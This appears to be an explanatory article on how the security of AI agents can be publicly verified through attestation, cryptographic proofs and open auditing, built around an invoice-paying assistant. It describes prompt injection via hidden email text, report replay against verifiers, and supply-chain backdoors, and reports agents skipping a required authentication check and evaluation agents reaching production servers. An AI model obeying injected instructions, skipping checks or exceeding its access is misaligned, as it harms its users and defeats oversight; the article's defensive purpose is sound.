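# Public verification of an AI agent's security: attestation, cryptographic proof and open auditing

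## What an AI agent is made of, and who controls each part

An AI agent is a language model joined to code that lets it use tools, keep memory and act on someone's behalf. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, but an agent can send emails or move money itself, so an attack on it can do damage directly. The agent's operator is the person or organization that runs it and the machines or accounts it runs on. Most of what outsiders know about an agent's security comes from the operator's statements. Public verification would replace some of those statements with evidence that anyone can check without privileged access. A verifier is anyone who checks that evidence.

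There is currently little for the public to check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It classes 23 as fully closed at the product level, and reports no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries and none on third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents. The agents were not tested for the index, so these figures measure how much developers disclose, not how secure their products are.

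### The parts of a mail-and-invoice assistant

A small firm might subscribe to a hosted assistant that reads its email, picks out invoices, checks them against a list of known suppliers and pays them through the bank's programming interface. A software company, the operator, wrote the assistant and runs it on machines rented from a cloud provider. The operator did not train the language model, but sends each email, with instructions, to a closed model. The owner of a closed model does not publish its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its output) and lets others use it only through the owner's service. This arrangement is common. Staufer and colleagues found that only the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models, while most other agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

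| Part, from the bottom up | Who controls it | What the customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and accelerator (the accelerator, usually a graphics chip, does the model's arithmetic) | The chip maker designs it and holds its signing keys; the cloud provider usually owns it | Nothing, unless the chip can sign reports and the operator passes them on |
| Firmware (code stored in the hardware, which runs first) | Chip and board makers write it; the cloud provider installs updates | Almost nothing |
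| Hypervisor (software that divides one machine among several tenants) | The cloud provider | Nothing directly |
| Operating system | The operator, usually starting from a standard Linux image | Nothing directly |
| Agent code | The operator, and the authors of every package it includes | The source, if the operator publishes it |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | The operator | Usually nothing |
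| Guardrail (code or a second model that checks or blocks inputs, outputs or tool calls) | The operator or a vendor | A description at best |
| Model weights | The model's owner | A model name |
| Memory (what the assistant retains between tasks) | The operator stores it, but anyone who writes to the firm can affect its content | Sometimes the stored notes |
| Outside tools (the mail service, the bank's interface) | The companies that run them | Sent mail and completed payments |

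The lower rows apply twice, because the model runs on a second set of machines that its owner controls. The operator can see hardly more of those machines than the customer can. The extent of this split varies by product. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding code of its ChatGPT Agent, whereas a business that builds an agent on HubSpot's platform depends on HubSpot for the orchestration and on OpenAI for the model. Staufer and colleagues note that every company in their index has at most limited control over what happens at external tools.

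A model name is weak evidence of which weights are running. Many owners also publish a model card, a document that describes a model's training data, intended use and test results. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that a model card is a disclosure and has no cryptographic link to the model in service. They also distinguish a model's identity, which a hash of the weights could establish, from an agent's identity, which depends on the system prompt and the tools the agent may use. For example, two assistants with identical weights can have quite different instructions about when to make payments.

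### Four ways its security can fail

Anyone can write to the firm, and the assistant will read the message. Suppose an attacker sends a plausible invoice with white text on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. If the model acts on the hidden text, the next payment goes to the attacker. This is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human users.

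*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) ranks the sources whose instructions an agent should follow: the developer first, then the operator, the user and finally the environment, which includes every email and web page the agent reads. In practice, tool output usually goes back into the model's input without being marked as less trustworthy, so instructions from the environment can override those from the other three sources.

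*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model was compromised at least sometimes, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers can easily send many emails, and even at the lowest rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough illustration, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failure, and some models resist particular tricks entirely. Newer models are still vulnerable. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports figures from the safety company Gray Swan, whose attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 tries and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.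 These rates are not comparable with the contest's because they allow several tries each.

Prompt injection can hijack an agent without altering its hardware, code or weights. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents on supercomputing clusters and describes a "hijacked authorized agent", which keeps its valid credentials and permissions and so passes every identity check. Likewise, the bank would receive a properly authenticated request from the right customer's assistant even if that assistant had been hijacked. Proving that the right code is loaded therefore does not prove that no email can turn that code against its user.

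An attacker who controls the host machine can compromise an agent without manipulating its model. While the assistant works, the firm's mail and bank credentials are in the memory of a rented machine, where a dishonest administrator or an intruder who controls the hypervisor could read them or alter the agent's code after it has started. Intruders do gain this kind of access to production systems. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI evaluation agents executed code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and reached private repositories and credentials.

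The main technical way to limit the host's control is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's software cannot read or alter. A TEE changes whom the customer has to trust but never removes the need to trust someone. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes agents running behind a guardrail in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. The design relies on Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code correctly and protect the keys, and it still sends all model calls to an outside service.

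The operator might move the firm's mail to a cheaper model that is easier to fool, or switch off a guardrail that was delaying payments, and the assistant's web page would look the same. The model's owner could also change the weights without changing the model's name, and the operator might not know either. In principle, these changes can be detected by comparing what runs with what should run. When the *Proof-of-Guardrail* experiment altered the guardrail code, the reported measurement did not match the expected one in any of the ten trials. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a simulation that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions just before each run. The simulation blocked the agent from starting after a model swap, a tool replacement and a prompt change. But the checks ran in the same process as the rest of the simulation, produced no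 signed report and did not cover the host, so a remote customer would still have to trust the operator to report the result truthfully.

Finally, the fault may come from a package that somebody else wrote and the operator included in its own software. Postmark, an email delivery company, said that an impostor had published a package called postmark-mcp under its name, built trust over 15 versions, and then added a backdoor that sent copies of users' emails to an outside server. The package connected agents to email through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the backdoor was a single line of code and that the package had been downloaded 1,643 times. It also reported that the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the backdoored version two days later.

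Official packages can also be compromised. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes two releases of Microsoft's framework for building agents, both published on 17 November 2026. These releases collected cloud credentials whenever Python started, even if no program used the framework. The framework still worked as usual.

A poisoned dependency also defeats a simple comparison of expected and actual code. An operator who unknowingly builds the assistant with a bad package will take the hash of that build as the correct one, and the running machine will match it. Signed records of how a package was built do not guarantee that it is safe. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that some of the malicious packages in that attack carried valid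 signed records because the attackers had hijacked the project's genuine release process.

### The basic cryptographic tools

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any size into a short value of fixed length. With the widely used SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so equal hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical. A hash of the code and settings loaded into a machine or TEE is called a measurement, and a verifier compares it with the value it expects, called the reference value. A match is of little use to someone who doesn't know what code the reference value stands for. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that an agent with proprietary code can prove that something ran correctly, but that this proof alone cannot convince an outsider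 that the code deserves trust.

A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In a toy version of RSA, an older signature scheme, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a message whose hash is 4, the signer computes 4⁷ and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 16. The verifier computes 16³, takes the remainder after division by 33 and gets 4, which matches the message's hash. If someone had altered the message so that its hash was 5, the check would fail. Anyone can factor 33 and work out the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits. Staufer and colleagues found that only one agent in their index, ChatGPT Agent, signs its web requests. The signature lets a website confirm where a request came from, but a hijacked agent's requests would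 carry the same valid signature.

The verifier also needs to know whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a named party, and certificates can form a chain. When the firm's browser opens the assistant's website, the site presents a certificate signed by an intermediate authority, whose own certificate is signed by a root authority. The browser already holds the root authority's public key. The root authority is the trust root here, which means the verifier must assume it is honest. Chip makers build similar chains for keys inside their processors, with their own key at the top.

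A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Suppose the assistant may pay up to 500 euros without asking a person, and the operator wants to keep this limit secret but prove later that it never changed. The operator publishes the hash of "500" joined to a long random number. Later it reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash. The operator cannot pretend that the limit was 5,000, because it would need a second input with the same hash. Without the random number, an attacker could find the limit by hashing every whole number up to 10,000 and seeing which one matched. A model's owner can commit to the model's weights in the same way.

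A Merkle tree commits to many records at once. Write H for the hash function and take four payment records, a, b, c and d. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs:

- left = H(H(a), H(b))
- right = H(H(c), H(d))
- root = H(left, right)

It publishes only the root. To prove that c is in the set, it supplies c, H(d) and left, which a verifier can use to recompute the root. The proof needs one extra hash per level of the tree, so a set of about a million records requires only 20. *Right to History* (2026) applies this structure to a log of an agent's actions. Its design treats the program that keeps the log as trusted and the language model as untrusted. The program's trustworthiness matters because a Merkle proof shows that a record is in the log, but not that the record was true when it was added.

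### From measured boot to AI services

Engineers first combined these tools on ordinary computers. In the 2000s the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, promoted the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip for personal computers and servers. In measured boot, each stage of startup hashes the next before running it, and the chip stores the results where later software cannot erase them. Remote attestation adds a signature over those results so a distant party can check them. Researchers at IBM extended the method to Linux applications in 2004. Remote attestation never became common among the general public, probably in part because ordinary computers run so many legitimate combinations of software that nobody could maintain a usable list of reference values.

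Public logs began as a response to a failure in the web's certificate system. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for google.com and other sites, and browsers accepted them because the signatures were valid. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, which the internet's standards body published as an experimental specification in 2013. Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public append-only logs built on Merkle trees, and site owners can search the logs for certificates they did not request. The logs make a false certificate hard to keep secret, though they do not stop an authority from issuing one. In 2018 Google's Chrome browser began to require proof of logging for new certificates.

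Apple combined the two lines of work for AI in June 2024, when it announced Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for its phones. Apple promised to publish measurements of the server software in a public log, and a phone sends data only to a server whose attested software appears in that log. Apple could do this because it designs the chips, the operating system and the service, whereas the operator of the invoice assistant controls none of the machines on which its model runs. At about the same time, Nvidia's H100 accelerators made it practical to run large models inside a TEE, but the models behind agents like the invoice assistant still typically run without one. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) calls the absence of a TEE the "dominant case" for cloud-hosted language model services.

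## What has to be proved: four different claims

A phone can check a server against Apple's public log to confirm which software the server has loaded. This check does not show whether that software produced a particular answer, how it scored on any test, or whether an attacker could make it act against its users. These four claims need different evidence. A company could truthfully call its agent "verified" after proving only which code it runs.

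### Identity, execution, property and security

An identity claim is that a given machine had an agent's code and settings, c, loaded at a given time. The evidence is a signed measurement h, and the verifier checks that h = H(c), where H is the hash function.

An execution claim is that a particular output came from that code. It can be written as r = f(x, s), where f is the function the code computes, x is the input and r is the output. The state s is everything else the result depends on, including the model's weights, the agent's memory and the random numbers used to choose each word. For the invoice assistant, x might be an email and r a payment order. The claim must fix s because the same email can lead to a different payment if the memory or weights differ.

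A property claim is that the system passed a named test. The test has inputs x₁ to xₙ, a rule that marks each output acceptable or unacceptable, and a pass mark k. The system passes if at least k of the outputs f(x₁, s), …, f(xₙ, s) are acceptable.

A security claim has the form "no attacker in class A can cause harm B". For the assistant, A could be everyone who can email the firm but has no access to the machines, and B could be a payment to an account the firm has not approved. Adding the cloud provider's administrators to A makes the claim much stronger. Cryptographers usually allow a tiny chance of failure ε, so the claim becomes Pr[a causes B] ≤ ε for every a in A. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti et al., 2020) defines secure attestation for small devices in this way. The attacker in that definition controls all the software on the device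 but cannot alter the hardware, induce faults in it or read its keys through physical side channels.

None of these claims implies the next. An operator could load the approved assistant on an attested machine but answer customers from another machine, using a program that costs less to run. The identity claim would then be true, but the execution claim would be false.

One remedy is to make the signed report cover the output as well. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) tested this on a software emulation of a Trusted Platform Module. The emulated chip signed the platform's measurements together with the hash of a recorded outcome and a nonce (a fresh random number chosen by the verifier). The check accepted the genuine record, flagged a changed model measurement and an old report replayed against a new nonce, and rejected a forged outcome attached to a valid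 report. The model measurement was a stand-in for a hash of real weights, so the experiment tests the protocol but provides little evidence of how well a physical machine would resist attack.

This binding is also weaker than r = f(x, s). It shows that software on the measured platform submitted the outcome for signing, but the verifier must still trust that software to submit only what the model produced. Re-running the model would be a more direct check. But Sokolov points out that if the model chooses words at random, a third party cannot reproduce the output without using the same random numbers and doing the arithmetic in exactly the same order.

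An execution proof covers only one input and does not show whether the output was good. If the code pays every invoice twice, the proof can still be valid, because it shows only that the assistant ran the code correctly.

Passing a test doesn't imply security either, because an attacker chooses inputs that the tester didn't. Even if attacks looked just like the test cases, an agent that fails on 0.3% of attempts would have about a 5% chance of passing all of 1,000 independent tests. An attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

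Proving a later claim doesn't prove the earlier ones. A mathematical proof that c is secure doesn't help a customer whose server has loaded something else, so anyone relying on a security claim about c also needs proof of the identity claim.

### What makes verification public

A claim is publicly verifiable if anyone can obtain the evidence and run the check without needing the operator's permission or having to accept someone else's verdict. A public check always relies on some trust roots, and whoever publishes it should name them.

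*RFC 9334*, the remote attestation architecture published by the internet standards body IETF, separates the verifier, which judges the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the result. In its "passport model", a machine sends evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport at a border. A relying party that sees only the result has to trust the verifier. In public verification, any relying party can do the verifier's job itself, provided it has the evidence, the reference values, the manufacturer's statements about the hardware and the rules for judging them.

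In certification, a specialist body inspects a system and signs a statement. Outsiders can check the signature but cannot repeat the inspection. In a private audit, the auditor sees source code or machines under a duty of confidentiality, and customers receive at most a report. Monitoring means watching a system while it runs and raising an alarm when something looks wrong. It covers only the inputs the system actually receives, and the operator usually does it. Any of these methods can reveal things that a public check would miss. For example, an auditor who reads secret source code may find a bug that nobody could find from the code's hash.

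Openness can also help attackers. The IETF warns that they can use evidence of a weak software version to choose targets, and it recommends considering the confidentiality of reference values and judging rules. Public verification needs this information to be available. An operator who publishes it has to install security fixes quickly, because everyone can see which machines still run the old version.

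### From "attested" to "secure"

Suppose a verifier receives a signed report with the expected measurement, and wants to conclude that no outside email can make the assistant pay an unapproved account. The argument needs six premises:

1. **The hardware key is sound.** This is false if an attacker has extracted the key or can exploit the firmware that uses it. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on AMD's TEE for virtual machines, note that researchers have extracted the secret behind the signing keys on first-generation chips, which allows forged reports.
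2. **The report belongs to this session.** This is false if the operator passes on a report from another machine or an earlier time.
3. **The measurement maps to known source code.** This is false if outsiders have only a hash and cannot rebuild the program that produces it.
4. **The measurement covers every part that matters.** This is false if, say, the report covers the agent's code but omits its system prompt.
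5. **Nothing relevant changed afterwards.** This is false if someone altered the code, the settings or the memory after the measurement.
6. **The source code has the security property.** This is false if the code has a bug, or if it does what its author intended and an email can still misdirect it.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If the premises were independent and a verifier were 95% confident in each, it could be only about 74% confident that all of them held.

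A correct report may not protect a session if the verifier doesn't link the report to that session. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) point out in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that the two sides must end the exchange with a shared secret. Otherwise a machine can pass the check with one program and use a different one to communicate. The check also has to happen. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes an experiment in which two agents, whose policy required them to authenticate each other, agreed in one run to skip the check in one direction. The paper concludes that ordinary deterministic code should enforce such checks and that the language model should not be able to influence them.

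Readers can't easily tell from a report whether it covers enough. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that a valid signature shows who produced a statement, but not whether the statement is true or complete. The simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, for example, checks the first agent that a request reaches but not the later ones. If the invoice assistant passed bank details to a second agent for payment, a report on the assistant alone would leave out the agent that moves the money.

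Tools raise a similar problem. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing an agent's tools at the start of a session and including them in the initial measurement. This would show that the agent had no other tools and that nobody had altered these since they were signed, but not that they were free of flaws or suited to the task. Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent with one tool that reads files and another that sends email can leak a document.

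Attestation supports the last premise least. Asad and colleagues write that a measurement is "identity, not behavior", and that the hardware will accurately report the hash of a backdoored program without any sign of the backdoor. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that for fixed, deterministic code, attesting the platform effectively attests the behaviour, and that agents are different because nobody can specify their actions in advance. Agents do differ in this way, but the claim about fixed code seems too strong. Fixed code always does the same thing with the same input and state, but its users may not know what it does, and attestation only identifies which code is running.

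### Time of check and time of use

The premise that nothing changed afterwards can fail, because a system that was in good condition when a verifier checked it may no longer be when somebody relies on it. Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. The IETF accepts that a machine's state might change immediately after it produces evidence, and aims only to make the evidence recent enough for the purpose.

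A nonce proves that the machine signed the report after the verifier chose that number, but the measurements inside the report may be much older. AMD's hardware, for example, measures a virtual machine's initial image, so a report signed today can describe what the machine loaded at launch several weeks ago.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues study the gap on small devices such as electricity meters. Malware could falsify a meter's readings all month and restore the original program just before the scheduled check. It can also evade checks at unpredictable times, because it can monitor the channel that carries the requests and erase itself when it detects one.

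They define security against this attack as a game. The verifier picks a start time t₀. The attacker then controls the device's software until a later time t, when it receives a challenge. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts its report even though the program memory differed from the expected content at some moment between t₀ and t. A scheme is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning.

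Checking often enough to meet this definition can take up most of the processor's time. On the kind of device studied, measuring 4 kilobytes of program memory takes 3.6 million processor cycles, or about half a second. If the fastest malware needs one million cycles to arrive, act and erase itself, the device must start each new check within one million cycles of finishing the last. The useful program then gets less than 1/(1 + 3.6), or about 22%, of the processor's time.

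Their alternative, RATA, adds a small hardware circuit that detects writes to program memory and records the time of the last one. No software can change this record, and the signed report includes it. The verifier accepts the report only if the last change came before t₀. A second version, for devices without a reliable clock, stores the verifier's challenge in place of the time. In both versions, malware cannot hide by erasing itself, because erasing is also a write.

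RATA works on microcontrollers, and its guarantee covers only executable memory. That is sensible on these devices because the processor cannot run anything stored as data. An agent's emails and saved notes are also data to the processor, but the language model may treat them as instructions. A record of every change to the agent's program would therefore miss some of the most important changes.

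### What public verification requires at each layer

Outsiders need the chip maker's certificates to check the hardware key, and a way to tie a fresh report to their own connection. They also need source code they can rebuild, measurements of every relevant part, a record of later changes, and separate evidence that the code is secure.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a design that measures many components: the graphics processor, the agent code, the language models, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) and the software monitor that supervises the agents. When the agent finishes, Omega adds measurements of the input, the user's policy and the result. It measures each component once and reuses the value to save time. The monitor contains the reference values for components loaded later. A verifier who accepts the monitor's hash therefore also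 accepts its builder's choice of which components are good, unless the verifier can inspect those values.

The table applies these requirements to an agent like the invoice assistant, running in a TEE.

| Layer | What the evidence must cover | Who holds the reference value | Can outsiders inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and firmware | That the chip is genuine, and its firmware version | The chip maker | Only in part |
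| Hypervisor | Nothing, if the TEE treats it as hostile; otherwise its code | The cloud provider | Rarely |
| Operating system | The boot image and its settings | Whoever builds the image, usually the operator | Yes, if the source is public and the build is reproducible |
| Agent code and guardrail | All program files, including outside packages | The operator | Only if the operator publishes the source |
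| System prompt and permissions | The full text and settings | The operator | Only if published; a commitment can show that they stayed the same |
| Model weights | The weights and any adapters | The model's owner | Yes for open weights, no for a closed model |
| Tools | The code of local tools, and the identity of outside services | The tool's author or the service's owner | Some local tools; almost never a bank's or mail provider's systems |
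| Memory | The content at each run and the source of each change | Nobody, because memory changes in normal use | The customer perhaps; the public should not see private mail |
| Input and output | A hash of each, tied to the report | Nobody; the parties compare them with what they sent and received | The parties to the exchange |

### Three test cases

An assistant can have public source code, a complete measurement and a valid report, and still be insecure. Suppose a programming mistake makes it check invoices against the list of approved suppliers by name but not by account number. An attacker sends an invoice under a supplier's name with a different account, and the assistant pays it. The identity claim is true, and so is the execution claim for that payment. The assistant may even have passed its tests, if none of them combined a known name with a new account. Only the security claim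 is false. Outsiders could find the mistake by reading the source code, but the attestation doesn't reveal it.

Suppose another assistant has no such flaw, but its operator keeps the source secret. Outsiders see the same hash every day, so they can verify that the program hasn't changed, but not what it does. The security claim is true, but they have no good grounds for believing it. The IETF distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice that somebody makes about it. A private auditor could read the source and sign a statement that names its hash. Customers could then check that the audited program is the one running, but they would still have to take the auditor's word that it is sound.

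In the third case, a verifier checks a sound, fully public assistant at nine o'clock. At ten, the assistant reads an attacker's email and saves a false note that a supplier has changed banks. The next day it pays the attacker. Its code, settings and weights still match their reference values. The payment also results from a correct computation, r = f(x, s′), where s′ is the state with the altered memory. A circuit like RATA's would detect no change, because nobody modified the program.

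Hashing the memory before each run would reveal any change, but the assistant saves notes all the time, so a change is no sign of an attack. A useful check would have to establish where each note came from and whether its author had any authority over payment details.

### Attesting behaviour instead of hashes

Haldar and colleagues recognized in 2004 that hash-based attestation proves something other than what its users want to know. They also foresaw the problem of long lists of reference values, since 20 optional patches to a program can be combined in more than a million ways, each with its own hash.

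"Semantic remote attestation" is a proposal in which a trusted virtual machine checks or enforces properties of the programs it runs. The virtual machine is a language runtime like Java's, which can inspect a program's structure and monitor its actions. A remote party sends it a rule or a piece of checking code, and the virtual machine applies this to the program and signs the result. Different programs can pass if they obey the rule.

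The first prototype was for a file-sharing network in which dishonest clients could flood a victim with traffic by announcing the victim's address as their own. The checking code confirmed that any address announced in an outgoing message was the client's own and that any file offered existed. Sending 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checks. The second prototype was for a volunteer project that searches for large prime numbers. The virtual machine ran the project's tests of each computer's speed and arithmetic accuracy so that the server could assign that computer suitable work.

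The arithmetic tests support a property claim. The message checks apply to every message the client sends, including messages its author designed to deceive. They could therefore support a narrow security claim, that no client can announce a false address, if the virtual machine and the checking code are correct and the client has no other way to send messages. The prototype did not cover messages relayed through several computers.

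Li and colleagues propose a similar idea for AI agents, which they present as new and call "behavioral attestation". It checks an agent's file access, network connections and tool use against declared limits. In one of their experiments, checking against these limits alone detected 75% of attacks. Rules like these work best when the harm is easy to define, such as a payment to an account that is not on a list. Nobody knows how to write a rule that distinguishes an honest request from a dishonest one for the same permitted action, and Otsuka and colleagues regard the inability to verify intent as the fundamental limitation of attestation and audit.

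Semantic attestation also depends on signed hashes, the method it was meant to improve. The verifier needs them for every layer up to and including the virtual machine and its standard libraries, because an attacker could replace a library's security checks with weaker ones. Haldar and colleagues' prototype had no trusted hardware, so its chain of signatures began in the operating system. A dishonest owner who controlled that operating system could have signed whatever result the verifier wanted to see.

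## Remote attestation: how hardware reports which code is loaded

Hardware attestation avoids the weakness of Haldar and colleagues' prototype by signing with a key that is stored inside the processor and that the machine's administrators are not supposed to be able to read. In the invoice assistant's case, the firm could find out which program will handle its mail before handing over any credentials.

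### The roles in an attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the IETF as RFC 9334, names the parties to an attestation, including the attester, the verifier and the relying party, and describes what they exchange. The attester is the machine being checked. It produces evidence, which is a set of claims about its own state, usually signed.

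To judge the evidence, the verifier needs reference values, endorsements and an appraisal policy. An endorsement is a secure statement, typically from the manufacturer, that the machine can produce trustworthy evidence. A chip maker's certificate for a chip's signing key is one example. An appraisal policy is the set of rules for judging the evidence. It might require an exact match with a reference value, a firmware version no older than a given one, or a program from an approved list. The relying party has its own policy for acting on the verifier's results, so a firm could let an assistant running on slightly old firmware read mail but not make payments.

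One company can fill several roles. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes one service that supplies reference values for its graphics processors (GPUs) and another that acts as the verifier. Nvidia also endorses the chips, so a customer who uses both services relies at each stage on Nvidia's claims about its own products.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the assistant's operator switches from an outside model to an open-weight model that it runs itself. It rents a machine with an Nvidia GPU and an AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE for virtual machines. The assistant runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never holds. The firm stores its mail and bank credentials in encrypted form, and a key server it controls holds the decryption key. This server is both the verifier and the relying party. The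 AMD details below come from Asad and colleagues. Intel's equivalent, TDX, follows the same general pattern.

The process begins before the assistant runs. A small separate processor on the AMD chip, called the Secure Processor, measures the virtual machine one page of memory at a time as the hypervisor loads it. If Dᵢ is the digest after i pages, the next digest is

Dᵢ₊₁ = SHA-384(Dᵢ, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

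Each digest includes the one before it, so the final value depends on each measured page's content, its location in memory and the loading order. The owner of the virtual machine can sign the expected digest in advance, and the Secure Processor will then abort the launch if the actual digest differs. Without a signed digest, a modified image can run until somebody checks a report.

When the assistant contacts the firm's key server, the server sends it a nonce. The assistant creates a new key pair for the encrypted connection, hashes the public key together with the nonce, and gives the hash to the Secure Processor, which includes it in the report's 64-byte field for such data. The nonce shows that the report is new, and the public key shows that the connection ends inside the virtual machine that requested the report.

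The Secure Processor then assembles a report of about one kilobyte and signs it. The request reaches it through an encrypted channel, so the hypervisor cannot change the contents, though it can refuse to deliver them. This is a simplified version of the assistant's report, with invented values:

| Field | Example | What the key server checks |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 9f3a… | It equals the digest expected for the assistant's image |
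| Report data | H(connection key, nonce) | It equals the hash the server computes from the key it received and the nonce it sent |
| Policy | Debugging off | Debugging is off, since it would let the host read the memory |
| Platform information | Boot-time memory check completed | The protections that the firm requires are active |
| Firmware version | 24 | It is no older than the firm's minimum, since old versions may have known flaws |
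| Chip identifier | 51c0… | It matches the chip's certificate |
| Signature | e07b… | It is valid under this chip's key |

The attestation report has no field for the agent's name, model or system prompt, so a verifier can learn about these only through the measurement or the report data.

To check the signature, the server follows a chain of certificates. AMD's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which covers a family of processors. The intermediate key signs a certificate for the individual chip's key. The chip derives its key from its firmware versions and from secrets that AMD fused into it during manufacture, so the key changes when the firmware does. The server can download the certificates from AMD, but it should already hold a copy of the root key. Otherwise an attacker on the network could substitute a false root and forge everything below it. The server also checks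 AMD's list of revoked certificates. These checks show only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report.

The GPU produces a separate report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reconstructs parts of its design from Nvidia's patents and a company talk. The GPU and the Nvidia driver in the virtual machine agree on a secret, from which they derive the keys that encrypt data passing between them. The GPU signs its report with a key that traces back to identities embedded in its silicon. According to a developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the verifier supplies a nonce, validates the GPU's certificates and signature, and compares the measurements of the driver and the GPU's firmware with Nvidia's reference values. By this account, the report doesn't identify which model weights the GPU has loaded.

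A valid GPU report is of little use alone, because if an attacker controlled the virtual machine, a genuine GPU would still process whatever the attacker sent and return the results to the attacker. Intel explains that the processor's TEE has to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data that flows to it. RFC 9334 calls this kind of system a composite device, in which one part, here the virtual machine, collects evidence from the others and passes it all to the verifier.

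Next, the server compares both reports with their reference values. The firm needs a value for the assistant's image from someone who has built it. Nvidia generates the GPU values along with each driver and firmware build, according to the *Introduction* to its reference-value service. Even a verifier that runs locally depends on Nvidia. Intel's attestation service can check GPU evidence locally, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

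If every check passes, the key server sends the decryption key over the connection whose public key was in the report. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the same arrangement for protecting models, whose weights stay encrypted until a key broker has checked the machine. The firm and a model's owner could therefore use the same reports to protect different secrets.

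Under conditional key release, a machine cannot read the firm's mail if its operator loads an unapproved program. But attestation does not limit how the approved program uses the key after receiving it. Key release also gives the public little assurance, because outsiders can see that the assistant works but cannot tell from this what the firm's server checked before releasing the key, or whether it checked anything.

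### A verifier that accepted old reports

The nonce shows that the evidence is fresh only if the verifier checks that the nonce it receives matches the one it sent. Sokolov (2026) found in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* that part of Project Veraison, an open-source reference implementation of a RATS verifier, lacked this check.

In the earlier experiment with an emulated Trusted Platform Module, Sokolov's own checking program had caught replayed reports. Veraison's verifier rejected altered reports from the same kind of emulated chip, but it would accept an old report in a new session. The code checked two conditions:

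- the signature is valid
- the measurement equals the reference value

The verifier omitted a third check, that the nonce in the report matches the one sent in this session. It did send a fresh nonce each time, and the emulated chip included that nonce in the signed data. But the verifier also copied the session's nonce into its result, which could mislead readers into thinking it had compared the two.

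The invoice assistant's operator could easily exploit such a gap. On Monday it runs the approved version and keeps the signed report. On Tuesday it loads a version without the guardrail. When the verifier sends a new nonce, the operator ignores it and sends Monday's report. The verifier accepts the report because the signature is still valid and the measurement matches.

Sokolov's fix adds a line of code that makes the report's nonce available to the appraisal policy and a policy rule that compares it with the session's nonce. With both in place, the verifier accepted a report in its own session and rejected an identical copy in a later one. The omission affected both of Veraison's schemes for Trusted Platform Modules, though Sokolov confirmed one by experiment and the other only by reading the source code. Veraison's scheme for SEV-SNP does compare the nonces, so it would reject a replayed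 report. Sokolov reported the problem in June 2026. In July a maintainer approved a change that makes the nonce available and adds tests for replayed reports but omits the policy rule.

A relying party that sees only a "pass" result cannot tell which comparisons the verifier made. Sokolov could trace the fault because Veraison's source code is public, and a similar fault in a closed verification service would be much harder for outsiders to find.

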